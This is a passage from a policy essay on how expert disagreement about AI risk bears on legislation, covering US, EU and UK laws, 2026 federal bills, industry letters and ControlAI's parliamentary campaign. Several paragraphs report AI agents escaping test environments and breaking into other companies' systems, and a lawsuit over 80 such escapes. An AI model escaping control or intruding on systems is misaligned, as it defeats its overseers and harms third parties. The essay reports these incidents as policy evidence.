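| 1% | $10 billion | Worth it | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 20% | $200 billion | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |

People who disagree greatly about AI risk can still support the same inexpensive rules, but they need to agree much more closely to all support a pause.

### Laws passed while experts disagreed

Legislatures have already passed several AI laws without waiting for experts to agree.

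| Measure | Main content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for risky uses of AI and for the most capable general models | In force since August 2024 |
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, audits, a way to shut models down, and lawsuits over severe harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws | A temporary block on most state rules | Senate removed it 99–1 in July 2025 |
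| California SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Signed in December 2025 |

The European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, while leading researchers were arguing publicly about the risk of human extinction from AI. Much of the law concerns uses such as hiring, credit and policing, so its supporters didn't need to settle that argument. The European Commission had proposed the law in 2021, before the debate about extinction became prominent.

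California offers a closer comparison, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on them a year apart. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, the critic whom Pelosi had cited, was one of the group's leaders. In its 2025 report, the group favored more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 included all three.

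This is the best evidence for a modest version of the hope that expert consensus can influence lawmaking. Experts had not settled how likely a catastrophe was, but a respected group that included a critic of SB 1047 had agreed on useful first steps. But SB 53 was much less demanding than SB 1047, and Anthropic, a leading AI company, endorsed it, so Newsom might have signed such a bill without the report.

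The Senate's 99–1 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws is weaker evidence of concern about AI than it looks. The House had put the ten-year moratorium into the 2025 budget bill. Governors, state attorneys general, children's advocates and musicians objected, many of them because they wanted to keep laws on deepfakes or online safety. After a compromise collapsed, even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. The vote shows that many groups opposed blocking state laws, but it provides little evidence of what senators thought about the catastrophic risks.

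### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has not passed a general law on the most advanced AI models, but it has passed narrower measures, such as the rules on military uses of AI in a defense bill described in Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* cites a count of more than 150 AI bills in the Congress of 2023–2024, none of which became law. The same Congress enacted about one in 70 of all measures introduced. At that rate, 150 bills would produce about two laws, so the lack of any is weak evidence that Congress was especially reluctant to act on AI.

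The main obstacle in 2026 has been a dispute over who should regulate AI. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have required audits of leading AI companies and suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good because it blocked state laws. Legislators could agree fully about the danger and still disagree about whether to block state laws.

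On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the safety part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act two days later. The incident may have opened a policy window, but the sponsors had published most of the bill in draft seven weeks earlier. Bullock also dates a change of mood in Washington to April, when Anthropic announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The skeptics in the 2023 forecasting study said they would give more weight to demonstrations than to theoretical arguments, and some politicians seem to feel the same way.

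*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major proposals that Congress had before it by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
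- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

Of the three proposals, only the SAFE AI Act has formal support from both parties, and its only Republican backer is Representative Celeste Maloy. Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. All three proposals will have to start again when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Even with the support of every Democrat in the new Senate, a bill would need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster.

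The executive branch has acted faster than Congress. In June the government used export controls to restrict access to two Anthropic models. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials could take these steps without winning 60 votes in the Senate, but they can also abandon them without Congress's approval.

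Public opinion appears to favor regulation. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which AI experts were more optimistic than the public, but both groups wanted more regulation. Hashim and colleagues report a more recent poll in which voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. As with clean energy, however, legislators may be able to safely ignore a popular policy if few people change their vote over it. They also have a reason to hesitate. García Martínez notes that technology companies and investors planned to spend up to $200 million in the 2026 elections, partly to defeat politicians they considered insufficiently supportive of AI.

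### When the experts work for the companies

Many people who build AI now agree that the US government should support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They made this request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, 2026. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures from employees of leading AI companies, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers included senior executives.

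The letter called for the ability to slow down, so someone who thought a slowdown unnecessary for now could still sign it. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI also described pacing as something that would be needed at some point in the future. Insiders disagreed on other questions a law would have to answer. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign another open letter that summer, which defended models that anyone can download and modify.

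In November Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, but opposed a general pause. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*, reports that Anthropic also delayed training its next model and asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help improve their successors.

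David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that a company is shaping the rules to protect itself from competitors, and it has some logic. If safety rules cost every developer $100 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose 0.2 percent of it, while one with $200 million would lose half. But rules can hurt small competitors and still make the public safer. Philip Morris's rivals made a similar complaint when it supported the 2009 tobacco law.

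Experts with a commercial stake are not neutral, but their evidence can still be valuable because they see unreleased models and know about failures that outsiders cannot observe. A company that reports its own product's escape from a test harms its reputation somewhat, which makes the report more credible. Its advice on the remedy deserves more suspicion, because the details determine who pays. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (October 2026) criticized a leaked bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases harder to prevent.

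Politicians may also discount the companies' advice for partisan reasons. In the Spanish experiment on Wikipedia pages, local governments ignored good advice from a think tank with opposing politics. If Republicans come to see Anthropic as an opponent, its support could cost a bill votes. A joint recommendation from company scientists, independent academics and people who had previously opposed regulation would be harder to dismiss.

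### What legislators do when briefed on AI

A few studies look at legislators and AI directly. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT became popular. Many felt poorly informed about AI. Democrats supported regulation more consistently, but most Republicans had come to support it by the second survey. Experts had not reached a new consensus between the surveys, so Republicans were probably reacting to the technology or to the attention it received.

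In a field experiment that Kaylyn and Daniel Schiff published in 2023, a think tank emailed thousands of US state legislators about AI policy. Legislators who received either a story or expert information engaged with the material more than those who received a basic message, and the two worked about equally well. Opening a link doesn't mean a legislator will vote for a bill, but the result suggests that expert information is no better than a story at getting legislators' attention, even on a technical subject.

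The largest recent effort to brief legislators on AI risk is ControlAI's campaign in Britain. Its staff meet parliamentarians one at a time and ask them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement cites warnings about extinction from Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads, but not the share of experts who agree.

lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* that 125 parliamentarians, about 9 percent of the total, had signed on to ControlAI's campaign by May 5, 2026. Of these, 93 were members of the UK Parliament and 32 were members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Among those who had a meeting and did not already support the campaign, about 48.5 percent signed afterward, but parliamentarians who agreed to meet were probably more interested than the rest.

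The analysis compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds that ControlAI recruited supporters unusually quickly. Its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. The analysis also has no control group. This matters little for the signature count, because nobody would have signed ControlAI's statement without ControlAI, but it matters much more when judging whether the briefings changed what members believe or how they will vote.

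García Martínez, who gave 140 of the first briefings, found that a member's party made little difference to how a meeting went. Staff and members had warned her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction." Recruitment became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, when members began introducing her to colleagues. Her account fits the evidence that legislators take cues from each other, but growing news coverage of AI could also have made recruitment easier.

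These members signed while experts still disagreed about extinction, so a consensus was not necessary to win their support. The effect of their support is less clear. One signer, the Labour member Alex Sobel, has introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to prevent the development of superintelligence. According to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, such bills from individual members rarely become law.

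ControlAI has much less access than the AI industry to the ministers who propose most British laws. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 through 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, but the imbalance suggests that they hear about the industry's concerns far more often than about the risk of extinction.

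Advocates can also influence which experts a legislature hears. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea credits the group's work with prompting a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses it names include two from ControlAI and several well-known advocates of stronger action against AI risk. Legislators who heard mainly from these witnesses would have learned a lot about the danger but little about how much experts disagree.

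### Ozone, carbon dioxide and AI

The earlier cases suggest some conditions that affect whether expert warnings lead to laws.

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party division in Congress | Small | Almost complete | Unsettled, with divisions inside both parties |
| Organized opposition | A few producers, who eventually accepted controls | Large energy industries | Rich companies that disagree about regulation |
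| Substitutes | Available for most uses by about 1990 | Improving, but replacing everything is expensive | Less capable AI for some tasks, but nothing equivalent for others |
| Visible harm | A hole in the ozone layer | Gradual warming and worse disasters | Cyberattacks and escapes from tests, but no mass deaths |
| Agreement on a remedy | Stop making the chemicals | Economists favor a price on emissions, but legislators do not | Growing for testing and published safety plans, weak for limits on development |

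AI resembles carbon dioxide in its economic importance, but as with CFCs, a few companies make the most advanced products and some of them have asked for regulation. The parties have not yet taken fixed positions on AI, which may give experts their best chance to influence legislators. That may change, as it did with climate change, which divided the parties much less in the 1990s than it does now. If one party makes AI safety its cause, a stronger expert consensus could have less effect on the other party.

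The harm from AI is becoming easier to see. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November over 80 incidents in which its systems had escaped control. A lawsuit could also force companies to disclose evidence that Congress has not obtained, as lawsuits against tobacco companies did.

### Which agreement would help most?

Experts have made more progress on what to study than on what the law should require. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out shared research priorities, such as better ways to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes that the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. A legislator can use these documents to decide which dangers to ask about, but not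 which of the three federal proposals to support.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a consensus forming on one remedy, which is to have companies write and publish safety plans. That agreement has probably already had much of its effect, because California and New York now require such plans. The next step would be to agree on which tests a model must pass, who should run them and what result should stop its release. Congress could write the answers into a bill that legislators with very different views of extinction risk could support. Narrowing the range of estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 would not answer these questions, though it would matter a great deal in deciding on a long pause or a ban.

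The most useful signatories would be experts whom undecided Republican senators trust, including experts who have opposed earlier bills. Another thousand signatures from AI company employees would probably add less. This is an inference from research on trusted sources and decisive votes, and nobody has tested it on AI legislation.

The comparison with earlier cases also has limits. Many leading AI researchers work for the companies that Congress would regulate, whereas atmospheric chemists worked mainly outside the companies that made CFCs. Scientists could measure ozone and lead year after year, but they have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the risk of one.

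Time may be the most important difference. Congress took 45 years after the Surgeon General's report to let the FDA regulate cigarettes, which changed little in that time, whereas AI models change within months. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, when the tests it required might already be out of date. If experts waited to agree before recommending anything, their recommendations could be out of date too.
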